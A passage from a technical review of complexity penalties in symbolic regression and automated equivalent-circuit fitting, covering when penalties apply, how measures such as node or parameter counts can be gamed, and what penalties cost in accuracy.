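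A simple form of crossover resolved the conflict. It joins two complete trees under a new node, then runs the search with parsimony pressure for long enough to remove the useless leaves. If the joined tree is then at least as good as the first parent, it replaces that parent. Joining two trees can add several useful leaves at once, so the search no longer depends on keeping each one before it brings any benefit. This method was efficient on both variants. Kötzing and colleagues acknowledge that their crossover is very different from those used in practice, but the result suggests that a search with strong parsimony pressure needs a way to make large changes.

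### During the search or only at the end?

Recent systems penalise complexity at different stages. FluxDisco and AutoREC (both 2026) include the penalty in the reward that guides the search. CosmoGen (2025) penalised the number of nodes only when it ranked the results. The Deep Symbolic Optimization reward in Kunjir and colleagues' 2026 paper also leaves out size, so any preference for short formulas must come from limits on the search or from the final choice.

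A penalty applied only at the end can choose only among candidates that the search has kept. If the search has kept C and D and discarded A and B for their higher errors, a final weight of 0.001 selects C, even though it would have selected B if B had been kept. Saving the best candidate of each size, as PySR does, prevents this loss, but it does not help with small candidates that the search never tried, and a search that rewards only fit may soon spend nearly all its time on large ones. A final penalty also does not reduce the time and memory used on those large candidates.

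For an exhaustive search like Bartlett and colleagues', it makes no difference whether the penalty is applied during the search or afterwards, because applying it during the search could not find a formula that the search would otherwise miss.

A penalty during the search has the opposite weakness. It makes small candidates more likely to turn up, but it can keep the search from reaching good large ones, as in the MAJORITY variant that needs two new leaves at once. The designer must also choose a weight before seeing how accurate formulas of each size can be. If the weight proves too high, ranking the survivors again with a lower one may not help, because the search may never have built the formulas that the lower weight would favour. If the designer then picks the survivor with the lowest error, the final choice again ignores size. FluxDisco avoids this last problem by ranking its final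 equations with the same reward it uses during the search.

One compromise is to search with a weak penalty, save the best candidate at each size, and choose the final penalty after the search. The weak penalty only has to keep the search among candidates of reasonable size, so its exact value should matter less. A proper test would require runs that differ only in when the penalty applies.

FluxDisco's published results do not separate the effect of its penalty from the effects of its other features. Its errors stayed below 2% on every test system, while each of the five competing programs sometimes did worse than predicting a constant. It also succeeded much more often than they did at identifying the terms that link a system's equations, except in the bacterial model, which no program recovered. But Durr and colleagues did not run it with $\eta = 1$, which would have switched the penalty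 off. They ran a version that did not use the user's knowledge of which quantities turn into which, and it identified the linking terms as poorly as the competitors did, even though its reward still penalised complexity.

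## Why can redundant parts survive a penalty?

AutoREC's reward deducts points for complexity, but some of its finished circuits contain parts that do almost nothing. Jaberi and colleagues trained and tested their agent on data generated from known circuits, so the circuits it built can be compared with what the data required.

### Building a circuit one symbol at a time

An electrochemist measures impedance by applying a small alternating voltage to a cell at many frequencies and recording the current. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current, including any shift in timing between the two. On the usual plot, a resistor and a capacitor in parallel (an RC pair) produce a semicircle, and slow diffusion produces a sloping tail.

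AutoREC's agent receives the measured spectrum and a string of symbols that describes the current circuit. Some symbols stand for components (resistors, inductors or constant-phase elements), and two stand for series and parallel connections. At each step the agent picks a position in the string and a new symbol to put there. An optimiser then fits the component values, and the agent receives a reward.

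| Result of the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid change, such as one that breaks the grammar or leaves the circuit as it was | −0.5 |
| Poor fit | −0.02 |
| $R^2$ above 0 on all three ways of plotting the data | −0.01 |
| $R^2$ above 0.5 on all three | +0.01 |
| Misfit $\chi^2$ below the threshold for that spectrum | Terminal reward |

The terminal reward is

$$\log_{10}\frac{1}{\chi^2} + \log_{10}\frac{1}{1-R^2} + P,$$

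where $R^2$ is now the average over the three plots. $P$ is the deduction for elements and nested parallel branches. A circuit with $\chi^2 = 0.00001$ and $R^2 = 0.999$ earns $5 + 3 = 8$ points before the deduction. During training, the episode ends as soon as a circuit passes the threshold.

### Results on five known circuits

Jaberi and colleagues generated 300 spectra from each of five circuits and used 90% of them for training. The agent passed the threshold on more than 99.6% of the spectra but matched the original circuit much less often.

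| Original circuit | Matches on training data | Parameters in original | Median parameters in agent's circuit | Expected from substitution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One RC pair | 100% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2. One RC pair and diffusion | 47% | 5 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| 3. Two RC pairs | 72% | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4. Two RC pairs and diffusion | 0% | 7 | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| 5. Three RC pairs | 0% | 7 | 10 | 10 |

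The agent's circuits have up to 43% more parameters than the originals, partly because the agent had no ideal capacitors to work with. Each capacitor it replaced with a constant-phase element added one parameter, the exponent. The last column of the table gives the total added this way. For circuits 1, 3 and 5, these substitutions account for the entire increase, so the extra parameters there are not a sign of over-elaboration.

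Circuits 2 and 4 are less clear because the agent also had to imitate the diffusion element. This is usually a Warburg element, which is a constant-phase element with its exponent fixed at one half. Replacing it with a constant-phase element whose exponent can vary adds another parameter, which gives totals of 7 and 10 and again explains the whole increase. But some diffusion elements already have two adjustable values. If the original circuits used one of these, replacing it adds no parameter, and one parameter in each circuit remains unexplained, which an unnecessary resistor could account for.

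The agent matched circuit 1 every time, even though it used four parameters instead of three, so replacing a capacitor with a constant-phase element must count as a match. This substitution therefore cannot explain the low match rates.

### Different circuits with the same impedance

A circuit can also fail to match because its components are connected differently, even if none of them is redundant. Take a 100-ohm resistor in series with an RC pair of 100 ohms and 4 microfarads. Now take a 200-ohm resistor in parallel with a branch that contains another 200-ohm resistor and a 1-microfarad capacitor in series. At very low frequencies the capacitors block the current, and both circuits present 200 ohms. At very high frequencies the capacitors conduct freely, and both present 100 ohms. They also agree everywhere in between, because both have the impedance

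$$Z = \frac{200\,(1 + 0.0002s)}{1 + 0.0004s},$$

where $s = 2\pi j f$, $f$ is the frequency and $j$ is the square root of −1. Each circuit has three components and needs all of them. An algorithm that returned the second circuit when the data came from the first would score zero for recovery without having added anything.

BioLogic's *ZFit and equivalent electrical circuits (EIS Equivalent Circuit) Battery*, a technical note from a maker of measuring instruments, gives a larger example. Four arrangements of two resistors and two capacitors fitted the same measured spectrum almost equally well. The note uses formulas to convert the fitted values from one arrangement into values for another. One resistance came out at 192.0 ohms by conversion and 191.9 ohms by fitting the second arrangement directly.

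One of those arrangements has two RC pairs in series, and another has one pair inside a branch of the other. Jaberi and colleagues found both among the agent's circuits for circuit 3, and point out that the two can have identical impedance but different physical meanings, such as processes that happen one after the other or at the same interface. AutoREC's deduction for nested branches favours the series arrangement, but nothing in the spectrum supports that preference. BioLogic chose a nested circuit first because it matches the usual description of an electrode reaction.

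These equivalences hold exactly for capacitors. They may not hold for constant-phase elements with different exponents, but a little noise hides the difference. Poihipi, Scott and Dunn's *Distinguishability of Battery Equivalent-Circuit Models Containing CPEs* describes a 2001 study in which Berthier, Diard and Michel could tell four such circuits apart with noise-free data, but not once the noise exceeded 1%. AutoREC's constant-phase elements often behaved almost exactly like capacitors because the agent was imitating capacitors.

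Rearrangement may therefore explain much of the 0% match rate for circuit 5, where the median circuit has exactly the ten parameters that substitution predicts. This is not proof, because other combinations of components also have ten parameters, and half of the circuits could be larger than the median. *Can interpretation of electrochemical impedance spectroscopy data be automated?* (2025) treats non-uniqueness as the main obstacle to automating this kind of analysis. According to its abstract, successful automation has relied on comparison with libraries of well-characterised data.

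### Components with almost no effect

The fitted values give better evidence of redundancy. Jaberi and colleagues found circuits for 2 and 4 with extra branches whose resistances were so high that almost no current flowed through them. One circuit for 3 had an additional constant-phase element that barely affected the impedance at any measured frequency. They concluded that the penalty was not always effective enough. These examples show that redundant components occur, but not how often.

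A large resistance in a parallel branch can have little effect on a circuit. Connecting a one-million-ohm resistor across a 100-ohm resistor lowers the combined resistance to 99.99 ohms, and raising the smaller resistor to 100.01 ohms restores it to 100 ohms. The optimiser can therefore effectively disconnect an unnecessary branch by making its resistance very large. The fit is then as good as without the branch, but the branch remains in the circuit diagram, and a chemist may look for a process that it represents.

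AutoREC's simplification routine removes only some of this surplus. It merges components of the same kind, and it converts a constant-phase element to a resistor or a capacitor if the element's exponent is close enough to the value for that component. Converting all three constant-phase elements in a ten-parameter version of circuit 5 would bring the parameter count back to seven. But merging cannot remove a million-ohm resistor connected across a constant-phase element. That resistor has to be pruned and the remaining components refitted. Jaberi and colleagues call for better tools to remove such components after the search and for a more principled treatment of complexity in the reward.

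Noise can make even a genuine component unnecessary for fitting the data. Poihipi and colleagues generated battery data from a circuit with eight parameters, then fitted six circuits in order of increasing complexity. Without noise, only the eight-parameter circuit reached zero error. With 1% noise, the circuits with six, seven and eight parameters fitted equally well, within the variation between runs, so the researchers preferred the one with six, which lacked a component of the true circuit. Nor could anyone have used the same data to show that a similar component in an AutoREC circuit was superfluous.

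### How an extra component could survive

An agent that simply maximised the terminal reward would never keep a component that does nothing, because even a tiny penalty would lower the score with no gain in fit. AutoREC's agent sometimes keeps such components, and several features of its design could explain why. These explanations are inferences, because Jaberi and colleagues did not test them separately.

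One possible cause is the rule that ends an episode when the fit is good enough. Suppose the data come from circuit 1 and the agent starts with four resistors in series. It can change one series connection to a parallel one and replace one of the resistors in that branch with a constant-phase element. The circuit then fits and the episode ends with one resistor left over. The agent could have removed this resistor earlier, but the extra step would have delayed the terminal reward, which is discounted. With a discount of 1% per step and a terminal reward of 8 points, a delay of one step lowers the reward's value by about 0.08. If $P$ deducts only 0.05 for the resistor, even a perfectly trained agent will keep it.

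The simplification routine would merge this resistor with its neighbour, but other components can be harder for both the routine and the agent to remove. The agent cannot delete a component directly. It can shorten the circuit by changing a connection symbol into a component, but this may also rearrange what remains. The stopping rule does help by preventing the agent from adding anything more once the fit is good enough.

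The agent also receives only the spectrum and the circuit layout, not the fitted component values, so it cannot distinguish a 100-ohm resistor from a million-ohm one. It has to learn from experience which layouts tend to contain idle components for which spectra, which would be difficult if the deduction were small. Two circuits that earn 7.95 and 7.90 points differ by less than 1%, and the agent's network, which has two layers of 40 neurons, has to predict rewards accurately enough to tell them apart.

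Because $P$ applies only at the end, no earlier reward discourages redundant parts. A large circuit and a small one both earn 0.01 for a moderate fit. Reinforcement learning can link a final deduction to the steps that caused it, but only after the agent has reached the end many times. Jaberi and colleagues found that the agent learned to fit circuits with more RC pairs much later in training, which left less time to find compact versions of them.

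The logarithms in the reward can also help components survive when they improve the fit only very slightly. A tenfold fall in $\chi^2$ adds a full point, however small the misfit already is. If an extra component halves both $\chi^2$ and $1 - R^2$, the reward rises by 0.6 before any added penalty. In the earlier example, $R^2$ would go from 0.999 to 0.9995. This difference would be hard to see on a plot, but the component would still increase the total reward if it added less than 0.6 to the penalty $P$. Noise limits how far the misfit can fall, but the synthetic data allowed very close fits, with $\chi^2$ below 0.000016 in every successful case.

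BIC also uses the logarithm of the squared error, so the logarithms in AutoREC's reward are not necessarily a mistake. If there are 100 measurements and both fit terms follow the squared error, BIC corresponds to deducting roughly 0.04 points per parameter from AutoREC's reward. By that standard, a much smaller $P$ would be too lenient and a much larger one too strict. The paper and its supplement give no value for $P$ and report no run without it, so readers cannot tell whether the penalty was too weak or how much larger the circuits would have been without one.

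### Circuits that were too simple

On real measurements, the agent often made the opposite mistake and left out parts the circuit needed. It fitted 19 of 29 battery spectra well, but its circuits for the other 10 reproduced at most one semicircle and missed the diffusion tail. It also proposed a fairly simple circuit for a cell that converts carbon dioxide, where three RC pairs might have fitted better.

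Jaberi and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the training data, in which the semicircles were usually distinct, whereas real ones are often flattened or overlap. AutoEIS, an earlier program that evolves new circuits for each spectrum and then filters them, also struggled with the battery spectra. In a single run per spectrum, it returned at least one circuit for 22 of the 29, but many of these circuits fitted badly. A heavier penalty in AutoREC would not supply the missing diffusion element and could discourage the agent from adding one.

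For real data, Jaberi and colleagues recommend letting the agent use all its steps and then choosing from every circuit it built. The examples they show are the circuits with the lowest $\chi^2$. Using all the steps avoids stopping too early, but choosing by $\chi^2$ alone ignores size, so the penalty can affect the result only through what the agent learned in training. They note that users can consider complexity when choosing.

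One circuit chosen this way, for a cell that produces oxygen, has three constant-phase elements, which help to capture a small semicircle overlapping a larger one. Jaberi and colleagues calculated the range of values for each component that was compatible with the measurements. Most of the ranges were narrow, but some were broad and lopsided, so the data only weakly determined those values. A weakly determined value can mean that the component is redundant, or that it is real but the experiment could not measure it well.

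The stopping threshold affects whether the search leaves out needed components or adds unnecessary ones. When Jaberi and colleagues relaxed it on the battery data, more episodes counted as successes, but a circuit with a single RC pair could pass without capturing the diffusion tail. With a stricter threshold, fewer episodes succeeded, but the resulting circuits captured more of the spectrum. They warn that too strict a threshold may encourage the agent to add unnecessary components.

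## Can the complexity measure itself be gamed?

AutoREC's penalty counts circuit elements, so a search can replace a resistor, which has one adjustable constant, with a more flexible constant-phase element, which has two, without increasing the penalty. Gaps like this are hard to avoid because a complexity measure is a proxy for the simplicity the designer wants. Gaming the measure means lowering it without making the result simpler. A search can do this without intent, just by keeping the candidates that score well.

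### One constant that stores a whole dataset

The clearest proof that a complexity measure can be gamed concerns the number of adjustable constants, the measure that AIC and BIC use. *One parameter is always enough* (Steven Piantadosi, 2018) shows that a formula with a single constant can fit any set of points to any chosen precision. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) explains how to build such a formula.

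Scale the measurements to lie between 0 and 1, write each in binary with a fixed number of digits, and join the digits into one long number. With four digits each, the measurements 0.75, 0.25 and 0.625 become 1100, 0100 and 1010. The constant $\alpha$ is then 0.110001001010 in binary, or about 0.768 in decimal. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so the formula

$$2^{4k}\alpha \bmod 1,$$

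where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, brings measurement $k$ to the front. For $k = 0$, 1 and 2 it gives 0.768, 0.289 and 0.625, each within 1/16 of the right value. More digits per measurement make the error as small as anyone likes.

Boué then replaces the dropping of whole numbers with a sine, which repeats in a similar way:

$$f(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{\tau x}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right).$$

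Here $x$ is the position of the measurement and $\tau$ is the number of binary digits used for each one. The measurements must be transformed before they go into $\alpha$, but the principle is the same. With suitable values of $\alpha$, this smooth, short formula produces drawings of animals, small colour images and the sound of a voice saying "Hello world".

Storing 1,000 measurements in $\alpha$ at 8 bits each takes about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. All of those digits are needed to get the last measurement right to 8 bits, because the formula reaches it after 7,992 doublings, which magnify any error in $\alpha$ by $2^{7992}$. A parameter count still treats $\alpha$ as one parameter, and BIC penalises it by $\tfrac12\ln 1000$ nats, about 5 bits. Description length counts all the digits, which makes the formula no shorter than a list of the data.

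The formula is also useless for prediction. Boué stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in 760 bits, and from the 96th day onward the formula gave random values.

An ordinary search is unlikely to find such a formula. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, enough to store only six measurements at 8 bits each. An optimiser would also struggle to tune $\alpha$ gradually, because a tiny change scrambles the later predictions. Boué instead calculates $\alpha$ directly from the data.

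Counting nodes instead of constants doesn't solve the problem. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) proves that a neural network of fixed size, built from sines and arcsines, can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. Only the weights change, so the network has the same number of units whether it approximates a straight line or a very jagged curve. Most functions used in practical networks lack this property because they involve nothing periodic. Removing sines from a search's permitted functions would therefore help, but rounding down to a whole number, combined with an exponential, has the same power. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) cites recent work reporting that some networks of this kind can be trained in practice.

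### Where ordinary candidates can hide complexity

Nested functions take up few nodes. *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression* (Kommenda, Beham and colleagues, 2021) compares $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$, which has four nodes, with $7x^2 + 3x + 5$, which has nine. Most readers would find the second easier to understand. Formulas with equal node counts can also behave very differently. Both $\sin(0.001x)$ and $\sin(1000x)$ have four nodes, but between 0 and 1 the first is almost a straight line and the second oscillates rapidly. In a system of several equations, if the penalty depends only on the longest equation, as FluxDisco's does, the shorter ones can become more complex without raising it.

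Programs offer more ways to hide complexity. A limit on lines of code doesn't count the code those lines call, and one call to a Python library can fit a model with thousands of parameters. In *X-ALPHA*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a search in which a language model writes programs to predict share returns, with a discount that favours simpler code. If a discount like this covers only the program's own text, moving a calculation into a library makes the program look simpler without simplifying the calculation.

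Helper functions can have a similar effect. Splitting a function with 12 independent paths into two with six or seven each puts both below the threshold for the erosion score in *SlopCodeBench*. The split may make the code easier to read, but readers may also have to follow the same decisions across two functions.

Simplifying a formula before counting its nodes removes some of these opportunities, but small errors in the constants can prevent the simplification. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition that counted nodes after algebraic simplification. One program returned a formula containing $0.19x_2^2$ in one place and $0.21x_2^2$ in another. If both coefficients had been 0.2, the formula would have reduced to the true one, so the measure overstated the complexity of a nearly correct result.

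### How the language decides what counts as simple

A node count also depends on which functions count as a single node. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (2024) takes up an old joke about drawing an elephant with very few parameters. It points out that anyone who defines an "elephant" curve as a basic function needs no parameters.

Less absurd choices can reorder formulas too. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, shows that one operation,

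$$\operatorname{eml}(x,y) = e^x - \ln y,$$

together with the number 1, can build everything on a scientific calculator. The table compares the number of symbols needed in ordinary notation and in this language.

| Expression | Ordinary symbols | Symbols using only eml and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $e^x$ | 2 | 3 |
| $e^{e^x}$ | 3 | 5 |
| $x - y$ | 3 | 11 |
| $x \times y$ | 3 | 17 |
| $x + y$ | 3 | 19 |

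The last four expressions are equally long in ordinary notation. In the eml language, an exponential of an exponential is much shorter than a sum, so a penalty on length would steer a search towards functions that grow extremely fast.

Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length, is less sensitive to such choices. Take two general-purpose programming languages, U and V. In U, someone can write an interpreter that runs programs written in V. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for the data $D$ gives a U program that also produces $D$. Therefore

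$$K_U(D) \le K_V(D) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on $D$. The same argument works in the other direction. This is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s.

If each interpreter takes 10,000 bits, changing language can alter the difference in length between two objects' shortest programs by at most 20,000 bits. So if one object's shortest program is 100,000 bits shorter than the other's in U, it must also be shorter in V. Formulas are much shorter than that limit. The three that Bartlett and colleagues compared for the expansion of the universe had descriptions of about 24 to 36 bits, so we can't use the theorem to tell which of them is simplest.

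The theorem also applies only to languages in which a program can define a function once and reuse it, which an ordinary formula tree can't do. Translating a formula with five multiplications into the eml language means writing out the long pattern for a product five times, so the length grows by a factor instead of a fixed amount. Letting a search define its own functions avoids the repetition, but the penalty must then include the length of each definition. Otherwise the search could avoid the penalty by putting an elaborate formula inside a definition.

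### What people find hard to read

If the aim is a formula that people can understand, researchers can test a measure against people. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected answers from 334 people, who each faced eight questions about randomly generated formulas. Half the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph. The others asked about its behaviour, such as whether the output stayed within bounds. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted

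$$\text{interpretability} = 79.1 - 0.2\ell - 0.5n_o - 3.4n_f - 4.5n_c,$$

as a percentage. Here $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations other than ordinary arithmetic, such as sines, and $n_c$ the number of times one of these directly contains another.

Adding a variable to a sum creates two nodes and one operation, which lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points. Putting a sine inside a cosine adds one node but lowers the score by 8.6 points. A node count therefore penalises the first change twice as much, although people found the second nearly ten times as harmful. The formula used to predict these scores is only a rough guide, since it explained about half the variation among 73 groups of similar formulas.

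An earlier study, *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data for classification tasks* (2012), asked people to rate 25 expressions. They rated long and nested expressions as harder, and expressions made of a few compact blocks as easier. A model based on depth, total size and the blocks correlated with the ratings at 0.96. Part of that correlation could be overfitting because there were so few expressions, but both studies found that nesting matters as well as length.

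### What searches have done under different measures

Kommenda and colleagues ran the same evolutionary search with different complexity measures on nine problems, 50 times each. Every search kept a Pareto front of accuracy and complexity and limited formulas to 100 nodes. When the measure counted only how often variables appeared, the most accurate formulas averaged 86 to 97 nodes, depending on the problem. When it counted all nodes, they averaged 21 to 61. The searches that counted only variables filled their formulas with parts the measure didn't count. They might have done so with no measure at all, so the experiment shows that a narrow measure fails to prevent growth, but doesn't show that it causes growth.

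Virgolin and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing a search that exploits its complexity measure. They compared searches that minimised node count with searches that minimised the loss of interpretability predicted by their formula. The table gives median results from 50 runs for the formulas found near the accurate end of the Pareto front.

| Dataset | Nodes (node-count search) | Predicted loss | Nodes (interpretability search) | Predicted loss |
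|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 4 | 7.4 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Tower | 6 | 8.4 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Airfoil | 5 | 2.3 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 1.3 | 7 | 2.9 |

On the first two datasets, penalising node count produced formulas that were shorter but, by the survey-based measure, harder to understand. They relied more on functions such as sines and logarithms, which perform a complex operation in a single node. On the airfoil and diabetes data, however, the node-count formulas were simpler by both measures, though they fitted the training data less well. Virgolin and colleagues judged the results with their survey-based measure and by inspection, and did not survey a new group of people.

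These experiments show that uncounted parts and dense functions occur in real search results, but not how common they are in general use. The evidence for the more dramatic tricks is weaker. Boué and Yarotsky constructed their examples mathematically, and the argument about library calls and split functions is based on how the measures work, not on recorded cases.

### Better measures and what they miss

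Penalising numerical precision defeats the one-constant formula. A simple check is to round every constant to three significant digits and score the candidate again. Boué's formula would then reproduce only about the first measurement, while a good physical law would usually fit almost as well as before. Limiting the size of constants is not always enough. *Neural networks with superexpressive activations and integer weights* (2021) notes that bounding the complexity of a fixed-size network may also require restricting its weights to discrete values. Neither kind of limit affects $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$, because it has no long constants.

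A designer can instead penalise functions according to what they do. Kommenda and colleagues' own measure gives a constant a score of 1 and a variable a score of 2. It adds the scores of the terms in a sum, squares the score of anything squared, and adds 1 to the score of each factor in a product before multiplying. For a sine, exponential or logarithm, it raises 2 to the power of the score of the expression inside. The polynomial $7x^2 + 3x + 5$ therefore scores $2 \times 5 + 2 \times 3 + 1 = 17$, while they report a score of 65,536 for $e^{\sin\sqrt{x}}$. Searches that used this measure returned formulas averaging 47 to 86 nodes, longer than those from searches that penalised the number of nodes, because extra terms in a sum added little to the score. The measure also gives $\sin(0.001x)$ and $\sin(1000x)$ the same score.

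Measuring behaviour directly would separate those two. *A U-turn on Double Descent* proposes one such measure, the effective number of parameters a model uses on unseen examples. It was designed to explain why prediction error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as the parameter count grows. The paper traces the second fall to a change in the kind of complexity that the extra parameters add. A serious weakness of behavioural measures is that they miss redundant parts, which don't affect behaviour. One 60-ohm resistor gets the same score as a chain of three that totals 60 ohms. Such measures can also miss behaviour between the inputs they sample. For example, $\sin(2\pi x)$ is zero at every whole number, so it would look like a flat line if tested only at whole numbers.

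Each measure has different gaps, so some designers combine several. *SysBio-SR* (Rao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the reactions inside living cells from changing concentrations, and penalises each model for two kinds of complexity. The first is the total number of nodes in its equations. A reaction that turns one substance into another appears in two equations, as a loss and as a gain, whereas simple decay appears in one. Replacing the basic rate $kx$ with the saturating rate $Vx/(K+x)$ adds four nodes per equation, so the same chemical assumption adds eight nodes for a conversion and four for decay. The second is the number of special rate laws, each counted once however many equations it appears in.

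Adding this second measure to a basic selection rule brought the chosen models closer to the true reactions, although their predictions were about as accurate as without it. The complete method still recovered few special rate laws. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best and both missed and false reactions lower the score, it scored 0.059 for the saturating kind above and 0.025 for another common kind.

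Combining measures also means choosing their relative weights. Rao and colleagues rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates, then average the results, so the weight of a node depends on the other candidates. If node counts run from 20 to 60, a difference of 40 nodes counts as 1, but if a 220-node candidate is added, the same difference counts as only 0.2. The theorem about omitted attributes also suggests that a search can still sacrifice any kind of simplicity the measures leave out.

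Human judgement can catch problems that no formula was designed to detect, but it is slow and not always independent of the measures. In the competition that de Franca and colleagues analysed, one infectious-disease expert rated her trust in COVID-19 models from 1 to 5. She could also see each model's accuracy and simplicity score, which could have influenced her ratings. People also don't always prefer the shortest model. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) finds the evidence on model size and interpretability limited and conflicting, and cites a 1993 study in which explanations that were too short clashed with experts' experience.

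## What does a penalty cost?

Even a complexity penalty without loopholes may do harm, because some data require an elaborate model. High expressivity, meaning that the candidates can represent a wide range of behaviours, allows both useless and necessary parts, so a penalty that discourages the useless parts may also exclude necessary ones.

A search can lose the right model in three ways:

- Its language or size limit excludes every model that is elaborate enough.
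- It permits the right model but gives a simpler, wrong one a higher reward.
- The right model would earn the highest reward, but the search never builds it, because the penalty rejects larger candidates along the way.

When researchers know the right model, they can find out which of these happened. If the search's language cannot express that model, the language is the problem. If it can, they fit the model's constants and compute its reward. If that reward is lower than the returned model's, the problem is in the penalty or the fit measure, and more computing time will not help. If it is higher, the search failed to find the right model.

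### Models the search cannot express

A restricted language acts like a penalty that no gain in fit can outweigh. Rao and colleagues give examples in SysBio-SR, which tests programs on recovering the equations of 198 published biological models from simulated concentrations. In the simplest reactions, the rate is proportional to a product of concentrations, so the equations are polynomials. Other reactions saturate, or switch on and off around a threshold concentration, and their rate laws contain fractions.

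Rao and colleagues could check the individual reactions proposed by three programs. Two of them, Reactive SINDy and SISR, could not express fractions, and they scored zero on both kinds of special rate law. The third, the team's own KineSelect, could express such laws but still recovered few of them, so a richer language was necessary but far from enough.

A good fit can hide the gap. One system in the benchmark, a model of the cell cycle, has a single equation,

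$$\dot x = k_1 - \frac{k_2x^9}{K^8+x^8},$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which the concentration $x$ changes. KineSelect returned $k_1 + k_2x - 2k_3x^2$, and SISR returned a similarly short polynomial. Both predicted the concentrations from a new starting point with an $R^2$ of 0.993. Neither program could have written the true equation. SISR has no fractions, and KineSelect does not let a substance regulate a reaction that consumes it. Lowering a complexity penalty would have changed nothing.

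A poor fit does not prove that the language was too small. AutoREC's agent missed the diffusion tails in battery spectra, although it could have added an element to imitate them.

Restricting the language can also help when data are noisy. When Rao and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of each concentration's normal variation, SISR recovered reactions slightly better than KineSelect, scoring 0.317 against 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without noise, KineSelect had led by 0.447 to 0.391. They suggest that KineSelect's richer language admits more wrong explanations of noisy data. KineSelect still predicted better at that noise level, so the choice of language depends on whether the user wants to identify the mechanism or make predictions.

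### Simpler models that earn a higher reward

The right model loses to a simpler, wrong one when its advantage in fit is smaller than the penalty on its extra complexity. This can happen by accident if the designer misjudges the scale of the errors. FluxDisco adjusts for that scale with a constant, $\tau$, and Durr and colleagues warn that without this adjustment the penalty can dominate the reward. The true rate law in their bacterial model has a complexity of 11. With a 1% penalty per unit of complexity and $\tau = 1$, a wrong law of complexity 5 with a squared error below 0.06 would beat the true law even if the true law fit perfectly. With $\tau = 0.005$, the wrong law's squared error would have to be below 0.0003.

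A simpler model that leaves out a true term can predict better than one that includes it. Suppose a formula is linear in its constants and is fitted to measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Leaving out a true term adds an amount $\delta^2$ to the total squared error of the predictions at the measured points, because the other terms cannot fully reproduce it. Including the term adds $\sigma^2$ on average, because its constant is fitted partly to the noise. Leaving it out therefore gives better predictions when $\delta^2 < \sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ and the part that the other terms cannot reproduce is typically 0.05 at each point, then $\delta^2$ is 0.25 with 100 measurements, and the model without the term predicts better. With 1,000 measurements $\delta^2$ is 2.5, which is large enough to justify including the term.

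Including the term lowers the error on the scoring data by $\delta^2 + \sigma^2$ on average. With AIC's penalty of $2\sigma^2$, the term is therefore favoured on average when $\delta^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$, which is the right threshold for prediction. BIC's larger penalty, $4.6\sigma^2$ with 100 measurements, tends to reject terms with a $\delta^2$ of up to $3.6\sigma^2$.

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression*, measured what happens as the weight rises. They started from a neural network that had learned from generated examples to write formulas symbol by symbol. Their method, TPSR, looks ahead before choosing each symbol. It completes the formula in several ways, scores the results and favours the symbols that led to high rewards. The reward is

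$$r = \frac{1}{1+\text{NMSE}} + \lambda e^{-l/L},$$

where NMSE is the mean squared error divided by the mean square of the target values, $l$ is the formula's length in symbols, and $L$ is the greatest length the network can write. The table gives the share of problems on which the formula reached an $R^2$ above 0.99 on test data, and the average number of nodes.

| $\lambda$ | 119 Feynman problems | Nodes | 14 Strogatz problems | Nodes |
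|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 84 | 92.8% | 83 |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 57 | 78.5% | 56 |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 50 | 71.4% | 47 |
| 1 | 91.6% | 47 | 57.1% | 43 |

On the Feynman problems, which come from physics lectures, a penalty weight of 0.1 removed a third of the nodes with almost no loss in performance. On the Strogatz problems, which describe systems changing over time, the same weight cut successes from 13 of 14 to 11, and a weight of 1 cut them to 8. With only 14 problems, the exact shares mean little, but successes fell each time the weight increased. On 57 datasets with no known formula, a weight of 0.1 slightly improved the average $R^2$, from 0.938 to 0.945, while a weight of 1 lowered it to 0.924.

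The form of the reward helps explain the losses. Suppose $L$ is 200. Shortening a formula from 50 symbols to 40 raises the second term by $0.04\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the shorter formula scores higher than a perfect longer one even if its NMSE is 0.04. Its $R^2$ is then at most 0.96, which counts as a failure in the table. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the shorter formula scores higher only if its NMSE is below about 0.004.

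Whether a penalty appears to reduce accuracy also depends on how strictly the experimenter measures it. Shojaee and colleagues tested TPSR on 400 generated functions like those the network had learned from. The share with an $R^2$ above 0.99 barely changed, from 70.2% without a penalty to 70.8% at $\lambda = 0.1$. But the share whose predictions were all within 0.1% of the true values, ignoring the worst 5% of predictions, fell from 33.3% to 21.3%. A user who needs three correct digits would therefore have found the shorter formulas adequate much less often.

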